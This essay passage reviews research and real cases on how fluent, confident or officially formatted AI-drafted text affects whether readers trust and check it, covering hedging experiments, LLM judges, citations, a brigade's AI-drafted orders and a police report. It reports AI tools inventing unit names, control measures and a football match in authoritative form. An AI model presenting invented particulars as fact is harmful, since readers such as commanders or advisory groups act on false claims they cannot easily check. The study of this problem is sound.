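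A second experiment used ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged to extremely assertive. Rewriting made the hedged texts more assertive and the assertive ones less so, until all ten had nearly the same moderate tone. About 200 people then read either the original or the rewritten versions of a hedged and an assertive text, and rated them from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Hedged: original | Hedged: rewritten | Assertive: original | Assertive: rewritten |
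|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Credibility | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Confidence level is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Readers trusted the assertive text more after it became less assertive, so a more confident tone cannot explain the whole effect. They may have liked the moderate tone, or the originals may have put them off. The most assertive original called its claims a "mathematical fact", and few real reports are so extreme. The extra trust also did not make readers more willing to use sweeteners.

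Other readers answered four factual questions about the library article. Those who had read the original got 81% right, and those who had read the rewritten version got 42%. They noticed that the rewritten version told them less, but only 1% could name the councillor who had opposed the project, while 88% knew what share of residents supported it.

For a headquarters, losing the source may matter more than the gain in trust. In the earlier example, the transport officer's admission that he had not driven the road is the kind of detail that a summary drops. A commander who reads only that the battalion will arrive at 0606 has no particular reason to doubt the time and does not know whom to ask about it. A written rule to keep sources and confidence levels might prevent this, but Ghafouri and Ferrara did not give the model one. They also used only one model and did not compare it with human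 staff, who lose details in summaries too.

### Correct forms with invented particulars

The same imbalance between form and content appears when a model writes an official document from scratch. Every order uses the same headings, but with different details. For example, an eight-digit military grid reference identifies a spot to within ten metres inside a square 100 km across, so 100 million references have the correct form. A model can learn the eight-digit format from training, but without a source for the location it has no basis for choosing the right digits.

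Unit names and citations have the same weakness. Armies number their battalions and regiments in regular patterns, so a model can combine real elements into an official-looking name for a unit that doesn't exist or is on another continent. A model that has learned the official citation format could use it to cite paragraph 4.2.3 of a regulation that ends at 4.1.7, a real paragraph that says something else, or one from a version no longer in force.

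Some fabricated details are easier to catch than others. Anyone who opens the regulation will see that it has no paragraph 4.2.3. A false grid reference almost always points to a real place, so a reader who looks it up on the map has to know where the unit should be to see the error. The wrong travel times that a brigade found in its drafts were also hard to spot, because each was a possible time.

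A model that has been given the regulation or the unit's current locations can copy these details instead of guessing, but the reader of the finished document usually can't tell which it did.

### Models as judges

An agency could have a second model review each draft, as the CIA's planned tool would by comparing drafts with the tradecraft standards. But models that judge text can respond to its style, as people do. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models assessed job interviews that had identical technical content but were worded either confidently or with hedges. A Llama model judged that 7 of the 11 confident candidates had at least a basic understanding, but only 2 of the 11 candidates who hedged.

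Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked models to judge answers with and without the reasoning behind them. In one test, 23.2% of the answers were correct. The table shows the results for two of the judging models as shares of all the answers.

| Judge | Reasoning shown | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
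| Qwen3-8B (weaker) | no | 38.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (weaker) | yes | 65.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (stronger) | no | 22.0% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (stronger) | yes | 5.8% | 10.2% |

Reasoning from a small model misled the weaker judge but helped the stronger one find errors, though the stronger judge also rejected more right answers. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, supplied the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning. Tu and colleagues think even DeepSeek's faulty reasoning looked convincing.

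To test the effect of fluency, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about the Earth's orbit. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original reasoning, 39.2% of the same answers when the sentences came at the end, and 18.4% when they came at the beginning. This does not prove that fluency alone had led GPT-4o to accept the answers, because a judge could reasonably take irrelevant sentences as a sign that something had gone wrong.

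Stronger models are now available. The judges also had to give a verdict without working through the problem or consulting a source. A reviewing model that can open the planner's notes could check the arrival time against them. Without the notes, it has little except wording and layout to judge the order by.

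## Experiments with people reading model-written text

Experiments with model-written text often record whether readers agree with the model, that is, give its answer as their own. Most measured belief or agreement, and only a few counted how often readers checked the text.

### Having an answer at all

A model's answer affects readers even apart from its style. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions online and let them use any resources they liked. One group of 114 worked without AI. The others also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from ones Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

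The comparison below leaves out the people who saw hedged answers.

| | No AI | AI answers without hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% |
| Said they had searched the internet themselves | 92.9% | 19.1% |

The fall in searching overstates how much less people checked, because people without AI had to search to find any answer, while the others also had links under each AI answer. But the three groups that saw AI answers opened a link for about a third of them, yet said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds. One participant said that if a link's title agreed with the AI, they assumed the answer was right. A reviewer who ticks a box marked "sources checked" could likewise have read only the titles.

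In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the advice almost stopped answering "I don't know", whether they had asked for it or the screen displayed it automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers paid for accuracy and penalised errors, people followed the advice less and said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

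This experiment measured agreement and confidence, and it cannot separate the effect of fluent wording from that of deference to a machine. But the result matters for staff work, where saying "I don't know" often leads an officer to look something up.

### Hedges and confident wording

Two other groups in the 2024 medical experiment saw hedges on half of the AI's answers. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

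| | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically reliable effect. This could be because they sound like an admission about the system, while impersonal hedges sound like a remark about the question. About 21% of the people who saw first-person hedges attributed them to the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones.

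It is surprising that the hedges made people more accurate, because Kim and colleagues had placed them at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Doubt brought no overall gain in the earlier experiments on hard-to-read type, but those students had nothing to consult, whereas the people answering medical questions could search.

The balance also depends on how often the system is right. Within the group that saw first-person hedges, people answered 52.0% of questions correctly when the AI was wrong and hedged, and 43.6% when it was wrong and did not hedge. When the AI was right, the figures were 89.2% with a hedge and 92.2% without. If *p* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, a random hedge improves overall accuracy when

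8.4 × (1 − *p*) > 3.0 × *p*

which means when *p* is below about 74%. For impersonal hedges the same calculation gives about 57%. In the earlier example, 80% of the claims in a headquarters' drafts were correct, so hedges scattered through them at random would make readers slightly less accurate. These thresholds are rough, because they come from an exploratory analysis of small differences.

People who saw hedged answers were not reliably more likely to check answers by opening links or searching than people who saw none. But within the first-person group, people said they had searched for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Tracking software recorded no such increase in clicks on the links. Hedges may have led some readers to use search engines, though the only evidence for this is what the readers themselves reported.

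Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had people choose between relying on an AI's answer and looking it up. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all fluent in English. Each person saw 60 difficult geography questions, half of them in English, with only the opening words of the AI's answer, such as "I think it's…".

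The table shows how often people relied on emphatic openings, and how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used such wording on a separate set of exam questions. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of the chance that an emphatic answer is both wrong and accepted.

| Language | Relied on emphatic wording | Emphatic answers that were wrong | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
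| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but this did not protect its readers, because the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers presumably hedge so often that readers take less warning from it. French and German hedges worked about as well as English ones, which is mildly reassuring for a NATO headquarters that drafts in one language and briefs in another.

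Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely even more on plain statements, which express no level of confidence, than on emphatic ones. Most lines in an operations order are plain statements. Removing phrases such as "it is definitely" from a draft would therefore not make readers more careful, and might make them less careful.

This experiment measured participants' intention to check, since they did not have to spend time looking anything up. They also never saw the answer, so they could not judge whether it was plausible. An officer reading an arrival time can at least consider whether a truck could cover the distance by then.

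*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 systematic review, found only three papers that had varied expressed confidence, with an average of 151 participants. They varied it in different ways (wording, numerical scores and supporting evidence), so their results cannot be combined into one estimate.

### Answers that arrive quickly

Readers can also infer confidence from how quickly an answer arrives. In seven experiments described in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had people watch humans or AI systems make decisions and estimate how confident each one was. The observers considered how difficult each decision was and how long it took. According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, they judged faster answers to be more confident.

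The observers also judged AI systems to be more confident than humans who performed equally well. This held for judgments about images and for general knowledge, but not for recognising emotions. When the researchers changed what people believed about an agent's accuracy, people's judgments of its confidence changed too. An officer who expects models to be good at arithmetic might therefore assume that a model is sure of a travel time, even if nothing in the draft suggests it. But the experiments measured how confident the system seemed, not whether observers believed it or checked its answers.

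Speed affects judgments of quality less predictably. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a laboratory study in which people who waited two seconds for a chatbot to begin rated its answers less thoughtful than did people who waited nine or twenty seconds. It also cites a 2020 study in which people judged an algorithm's predictions less accurate when it produced them slowly.

Chen and colleagues ran their own study on the French government's site compar:IA, where visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. From March 2026, when a visitor entered an opening question that a model had already answered, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, or showed a stored answer all at once. Some of the stored texts appeared in both ways, so the researchers could compare the two displays with identical wording.

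Across 265 such texts, excluding votes with no winner, the same answer won 57% of votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters more often described the instant version as superficial, incomplete or incorrect, although the wording was identical. The site's designers had expected faster answers to seem more fluent and reliable.

Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, found a smaller effect in an experiment with 297 people. They showed text at different speeds, and participants rated its quality highest at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read. Text that filled in backwards or in random order seemed less trustworthy.

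Both results may arise because people give credit for work they can watch, or because text that appears gradually is easier to follow. The French votes don't show which explanation is right. They also measured preference, which is closer to whether people believe a text than to whether they check it.

The planner who generates an order watches the text appear, but the officer who receives it gets the whole document at once, whoever wrote it. What the planner sees could matter, because the planner still has the notes and can check the draft more easily than anyone else.

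People also ask fewer follow-up questions when they have to wait. In more than 324,000 conversations on the French site, each doubling of the time a first exchange took lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points. A slow tool on a crowded military network might discourage follow-up questions in the same way. These questions are only a weak form of checking, since the model may repeat its mistake.

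### Length and explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the extra material in a longer answer helps readers judge if the answer is right. Each of 301 Americans saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all much weaker than current ones.

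The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model itself assigned to its answer, which users do not normally see. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' probabilities ranked the right answer higher about 75 to 78% of the time. People who read the models' normal explanations ranked the right answer higher only 59 to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

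In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, the middle ones had 24 to 34 words, and the longest had 64 to 115. Doubtful wording lowered people's confidence in the answer. Longer explanations raised it, but people who read them were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The success rate was 54% with the longest explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance.

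Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's own probability. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But matching the wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. These readers lacked the knowledge to correct the model, so knowing when to doubt it was of little use without a source to check. Steyvers and colleagues measured belief and agreement, and they told people not to look anything up for the short-answer questions.

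In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 Americans each answered eight hard factual questions with help from an AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers were a single sentence, and others also had an explanation, clickable sources or both. The researchers tracked whether people opened the sources.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Opened a source when it was right | Opened a source when it was wrong |
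|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | none given | none given |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | none given | none given |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.0% | 22.1% |

When Theta gave neither an explanation nor sources, its wrong answers were more persuasive than its right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. An explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. But when a wrong answer had both an explanation and sources, agreement was only slightly lower than when it had neither. Intelligence assessments normally have both, since they argue for their judgments and describe the sources behind them.

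People opened a source slightly less often when there was also an explanation. The difference could be due to chance (p = .086), but it would worry a headquarters if it were real. A reader who sees a paragraph of reasons under a claim may feel that somebody has already checked it.

Some explanations contradicted the answers they were supposed to support. One question asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta's answer was yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planned them, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

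The result suggests one reason to keep the calculation in a draft. In the earlier example, an order containing "42 km at 20 km/h, arrive 0515" would contradict itself, and a reader could notice this without any other document. Still, most people in the experiment accepted the wrong answer even when the contradiction was on the page.

### Citations, opened and unopened

Citations can reassure readers who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust than those who did not.

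Ding and colleagues had predicted this because they saw trust as the opposite of monitoring, so people who trust someone do not keep checking on them. Distrust may have led some readers to open citations, but opening an irrelevant citation should also reduce trust. Because people chose whether to check, the experiment does not show how much each process contributed.

In the Theta experiment, people who opened a source rated the answer's justification lower than people who did not, by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale when Theta was right and by 0.79 when it was wrong. If general distrust explained all of this, the two gaps should have been closer. The larger gap for wrong answers suggests that some people lowered their rating because of what they read in the source, although suspicious wording in those answers could also have prompted people to open it.

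Opening a source helped somewhat. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them and 19.5% for those who had no sources. Most people who opened a source still answered incorrectly, even though the sources were generally accurate and relevant. They may have skimmed the page or read it as supporting what Theta had already told them. A record that someone opened a document therefore does not show that they compared the claim with it.

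Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, 45 opened at least one every time sources were available, and the rest did so occasionally. With the same variation in a headquarters, whether a draft was checked would depend heavily on which officer reviewed it. Participants spent an average of 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they did not.

In some ways, these conditions made checking easy, because the links worked and anyone could read the pages. A reader who lacks the clearance to open a cited intelligence document is still reassured by the citation but cannot check it.

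### Polished fabrications

Zhang and colleagues, whose "Fluency Trap" argument appeared earlier, ran the experiment closest to the problem of a well-written false draft. They prepared two short academic summaries on each of three topics (silk, matcha tea and quantum computing), one accurate and one fabricated, similar in length, tone and scholarly style. The fabricated silk summary, for example, credited an invented "Hua Dynasty".

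Eighty-one people without expert knowledge each rated three summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One summary had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified and by which sources. The text was the same width in all three, so layout could not explain the differences in ratings. The experiment measured how much readers believed the summaries, and they had no sources to open.

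| Display | Fabricated text | True text | Gap (true minus fabricated) | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| "Made with AI" | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 | 0.68 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 | 1.82 |

When the summaries had no label, readers rated the fabrications slightly higher than the true ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .43). Several readers cited style as a reason for their ratings. One said the summaries sounded "believable and well written", and another had judged them by how the text flowed.

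Readers may still have had some ability to tell true summaries from fabricated ones. All the unlabelled true summaries were about quantum computing, while all the unlabelled fabrications were about silk or matcha. Readers may have rated the quantum summary lower because the subject is strange and difficult, which would have hidden some ability to detect the fabrications. The sample was also small. If the three groups of readers were equal in size, only 27 people rated an unlabelled true summary, and the data would be compatible with a real advantage for true text of up to about 0.6 points.

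The experiment also included no clumsily written version of any summary, so it can show that polish did not distinguish true text from false, but not how much polish increased readers' belief.

The evidence panel worked very well, but it was always right. Zhang and colleagues set it by hand to show strong evidence for true summaries and none for fabrications, in order to test whether readers would use accurate information if they had it. They also built a working version, which calculates a score in four steps:

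1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. A search engine looks for pages about each claim.
3. The program scores each page by the reputation of its website and by how many of the claim's keywords appear in the search result.
4. The model answers the original question five times, and the program counts how many pairs of answers contradict each other.

The score combines these results as

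score = (1 − *P*) × tanh[(1/5) × Σ *s*^1.2]

where *P* is the share of contradictory pairs, *s* is the total support for one claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. The function tanh keeps the score below 1. Support from one page equals its reputation, from 0.1 to 1, times the cube of the share of keywords found, so a page with half the keywords counts for only an eighth as much as a page with all of them.

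Suppose a text has five claims, and each has one highly reputable page containing every keyword. The sum is 5. If the five answers agree, the score is tanh(1), or 0.76. If the answers in four of the ten possible pairs contradict each other, the score falls to 0.46.

The researchers tested this version on 200 answers, of which 41 were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, the score ranked the right one higher 53.5% of the time (AUC 0.535), barely better than chance. Search support alone did so 47.0% of the time, and counting contradictions alone 60.1%. Counting contradictions did much better on questions about recent events, but that set included only three wrong answers.

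The formula helps explain the weak result. An invented claim with no support adds zero to the sum rather than lowering it, so a false sentence among many well-sourced ones barely changes the score. The program also picks its keywords from words that begin with a capital letter, so it ignores times and other numbers. If it checked the order in the earlier example, it could count a page saying that the battalion would reach Assembly Area OAK at 0606 as full support for the claim that the battalion would arrive at 0515.

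Readers relied on the panel so heavily that a misleading one might be worse than none. The panel made no mistakes in the experiment, so nobody knows how readers would have responded to a fabrication marked as verified. The plain banner was less informative but also had some effect, perhaps because people took it as a warning, as one reader said explicitly.

### Layout and official templates

Readers say that layout affects their judgment, but the direct evidence is limited. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models rewrite six human-written posts from before 2020, using four different prompts. On average, the rewritten posts had 42% more words, 92% more paragraphs and 64% more line breaks. 214 people each rated one original post and three rewritten versions of other posts, without knowing that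 AI was involved.

Rewriting posts with AI made almost no difference to trust. Rewritten posts scored 0.016 points higher on a five-point scale, and the data rule out an average advantage of more than about 0.13 points. People also had little idea which posts AI had rewritten, identifying the author correctly in 49% of their judgments.

Afterwards, 96% said they had judged the posts by content, 79% by writing style, 61% by formatting and 26% by length. These answers may not reflect what actually influenced them, because people often cannot tell which features of a text have swayed them. Few said they judged by length, yet longer explanations clearly raised people's confidence in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, although the tasks were different.

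The most elaborate prompt told the models to add an idea that was not in the original post. Readers trusted these posts about 0.23 points more than posts the models had only refined, although the original author had never confirmed the added idea. The prompt also asked for a more engaging post, so the added idea may not have caused the increase by itself. This result is more worrying for staff drafts, because a planner who asks a model to "fill out" a thin paragraph is making a similar request.

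The study cannot separate the effect of layout from that of wording, because the models changed the wording and the spacing together. It also provides little evidence about official formatting. More paragraphs make a LinkedIn post easier to scan, but they do not suggest that a headquarters has approved it, the way numbered paragraphs, classification markings and a signature block do. The experiments on secrecy labels and source grades tested some of those signs, but not on text that readers knew or suspected a model had written.

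None of the experiments described here compared how many readers checked the same model draft in an official template and in plain text. In a simple test, one group could read the paragraph with the 0515 arrival in a formatted order, and another could read the same words in an email. Both groups could open the planner's notes with one click, and the experimenter would record who opened them and who corrected the time.

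The difficulty would be finding enough readers. Suppose 28% of people opened the notes when the draft was an email and 22% when it was a formatted order, which is about how often people opened sources in the Theta experiment. If each person read one version, researchers would need about 800 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. By comparison, researchers recruited 74 intelligence analysts for the experiment on source grades. They would need fewer people if each one read several drafts, but readers who caught an error in the first might then check all the others.

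## Cases from military staffs, police and intelligence agencies

Researchers have not yet put a model's draft into an official template and counted how many people check it, but some institutions have already used such drafts in training or at work. Most of the accounts come from participants or official inquiries. They show how documents went wrong when several people worked under deadlines, but they can't isolate the effect of wording or format because nobody varied one factor at a time.

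### A brigade order drafted from speech

The fullest military account, published by the Modern War Institute, is by three captains who served on the staff of a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Twelve hours into planning a defensive operation, the lead plans officer put on a headset, stood at a map and talked through the plan for 20 minutes. The intelligence and fire support officers added details as he spoke, and software transcribed everything. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the correct format.

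The brigade produced three complete orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours. Army headquarters are supposed to use no more than a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to the units below them. The captains report that the brigade followed this rule, which implies that the battalions had at least 46 hours to prepare each time.

Over the planning cycle the staff found four kinds of error in the AI's output:

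- wrong unit designations;
- inverted phase lines (a phase line is a named line on the map that units use to coordinate their movement);
- invented names for control measures, the lines, points and areas that organise a plan;
- the travel times, wrong by 30 to 60 minutes, mentioned earlier.

The captains warn that any of these errors could have led units to miss a meeting or soldiers to fire on their own side. They call the problem "hidden confidence" because the text was grammatical and in the right style, and nothing marked the errors.

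The brigade's section chiefs caught these errors, so in the best-documented military case, correct formatting did not stop people from checking. The captains credit training and discipline, and say the chiefs refused to treat AI output as validated. It probably also helped that officers had built the plan by hand before the tool drafted the order, and that some had added to the spoken version. They could compare the draft with what they had meant, and the invented names with those in the original order. A company commander who receives only the finished order cannot make either comparison. If the staff had also asked the model to devise the plan, they would have had no human version to compare with the draft.

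The captains do not report how many errors there were or how many statements were reviewed, so nobody can calculate an error rate or the share of errors the chiefs caught. They also do not compare these drafts with orders that tired officers wrote unaided. They argue that fast drafting frees time for thought, but do not report how much of that time the staff spent on checking. They introduced the tools themselves and recommend them to other brigades, though they were open about the failures.

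The tools in this exercise ran on a connected, unclassified network, so the staff could presumably open any document they needed. On an operation, some sources might be in a restricted compartment or on a network that the enemy was jamming.

The same brigade also used AI to prompt scrutiny of its plan. Its executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery support if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early, and took them to a staff meeting. Such a question might expose a problem like the timing error in the invented 0515 order, if someone then did the calculation.

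### A war-game plan that looked valid

Officers at the US Army War College were slower to find a mistake. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a war game on 18 July 2025 in which one team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. Once the organisers allowed it, the players immediately asked Donovan for a solution.

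The AI's plan ignored resource limits but looked valid, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, they realised it would not work. One player still defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

The plan's plausible appearance may have discouraged anyone from comparing it with the available resources. But the player defended the plan by citing the machine, not the plan's quality, which looks more like automation bias. Wilcox and Metcalf also blame anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, but a crude plan on a whiteboard could have the same effect. To tell these explanations apart, the organisers would have had to vary the plan's polish and its supposed author, as in the experiment outlined earlier.

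In a second exercise, on 1 July 2025, student strategists used the same system to draft an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the system's first recommendation, so they did not simply defer to it. But neither they nor the system mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf treat this as a limit of machine reasoning. However, the scenario did not mention Taiwan and the students missed it too, so the episode shows only that the system did not make up for their oversight.

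An omission like this is hard to find, because a reviewer can check every sentence of a draft against its source and find them all correct without noticing what was left out.

Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They also report that language models were unreliable at calculation and geographic reasoning in other War College experiments, which fits the wrong travel times and inverted phase lines at Fort Polk. They add that the technology has improved since then.

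### An invented match in a police report

The best publicly documented case comes from the police. The Birmingham football club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police recommended to a safety advisory group, which advises the city council on the safety of events, that no Maccabi fans should attend. The decision to exclude them caused an international controversy, and the Home Secretary commissioned an inspection.

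*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the findings on this match. The team led by Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, interviewed 20 people and collected about 200 documents. The police had changed their minds about admitting away fans after talking to Dutch officers and reading official Dutch reports about disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. They then described that disorder to the advisory group four times.

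| Date in 2025 | What the police provided | What Cooke found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | Spoken briefing | No material inaccuracy, apart from the number of flags burned |
| 10 October | Letter | Several inaccurate statements and an unbalanced account |
| 16 October | Spoken briefing, after which the group advised excluding away fans | None of the letter's inaccuracies |
| 24 October | Written report | Inaccuracies from the letter, and further ones |

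Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report.

| Claim in the report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in the UK on 9 November 2023 | The match never took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders put the figure at 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
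| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One Dutch report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
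| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

A member of the force told inspectors that the match against West Ham was "an AI hallucination" from Microsoft Copilot. The report gave the competition, the stage and the exact date, and the sentence would not have looked odd to a reader who did not follow football. This claim was also the easiest of the eight to disprove, because anyone could have looked up the match.

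It is less clear how many of the other claims came from AI. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, cites confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It adds that some material in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search, but does not identify the statements. People were responsible for at least one error, the figure of 5,000 officers, which the chief constable later admitted was a "professional assumption".

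### Official form or other causes

Cooke concludes that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, influenced both the content of the police assessments and how strongly the force presented them, and the committee agrees. Neither inquiry blames the look of the report.

The errors themselves support this, since seven of the eight made the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse than it was. The eighth, the invented match, did neither by itself. If each of the seven had been equally likely to exaggerate or understate, the chance of all seven exaggerating would be 1 in 128. That figure is only illustrative, because the claims were not independent and Cooke did not present his list as complete. But a smooth draft would let through errors in both directions, so something else must explain why these seven all exaggerated.

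The force's procedures had also failed before anyone read the report. Some of its content had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence was not involved in preparing it. As a result, according to Cooke, the force did not validate all the information it relied on. The force had already assessed official Dutch reports that contradicted its claims about the river and the injured officers.

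The report's official form could still have affected its readers. The advisory group's chair had asked for "robust" information and intended the group to use the report to reassess the risk from scratch. Readers of such a report would normally infer that intelligence staff had validated it, but in this case the staff had not. As with a signed operations order, readers could not tell from the document what procedure had been followed.

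There are simpler explanations for why the spoken briefings were accurate and the written report was not, though the contrast seems to support the same conclusion. The report contained far more material than the briefings, so it had more room for errors. The police also wrote it after heavy public criticism, when they needed to justify advice they had already given. The Home Affairs Committee thought the group's request for more justification gave the police a chance to harden their evidence until it included false claims.

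The report also could not have influenced the group's advice on 16 October to exclude the fans, because the group received the report eight days later. The committee thinks that the group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. The group's members were already deferring to the police when they had only a letter and two spoken briefings. The letter's errors may still have mattered, because Cooke thinks they would have been in the commanders' minds when the commanders made their recommendation.

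Of the three cues, confident tone has the most support in the inquiries. Cooke lists several actions whose combined effect "shouldn't be underestimated", including how commanders asserted their assessment, the terms they used, the unusually large number of police at the meetings, and their seniority. He concludes that the force argued so emphatically that the group had little or no choice but to accept the exclusion. This confidence came mostly from people at the meetings, not from an AI model.

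Nobody had told the group's members that AI was involved, so automation bias cannot explain why they accepted the report. The chief constable did not know either. He told Parliament on 1 December that the false match came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this by letter six days later. Automation bias might explain why the person who ran the search believed the answer, but neither inquiry describes that person's thinking.

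The police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but the evidence they gave the group concentrated on the risk from Maccabi fans. Someone who checked every sentence of the report would not have found this omission, which is like the missing mention of Taiwan in the strategists' exercise.

### How the false claims spread

Readers could have found one of the errors by comparing two police documents. The letter of 10 October said the Dutch police had deployed 2,000 officers, and the report two weeks later said 5,000. The report added that the 5,000 were deployed over several days, which may have seemed to explain the difference. The committee's account does not mention anyone on the group asking about the discrepancy.

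Claims also became firmer as officers repeated them. The report said that "approximately" 500–600 fans had "apparently" targeted Muslim communities intentionally. Four weeks later, on 21 November, an assistant chief constable wrote to Parliament, without either hedge, that between 500 and 600 fans had "deliberately targeted" those communities. Hedges disappeared in much the same way when a model rewrote the library article, but there is no sign that a model wrote this letter. An officer told inspectors that the force had also drawn its main messages for the media from the report.

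The Sunday Times obtained a document that Cooke believes was the report and asked the Dutch police about some of the details. It published its doubts on 23 November, a month after the advisory group received the report. Outsiders rarely check staff documents this much.

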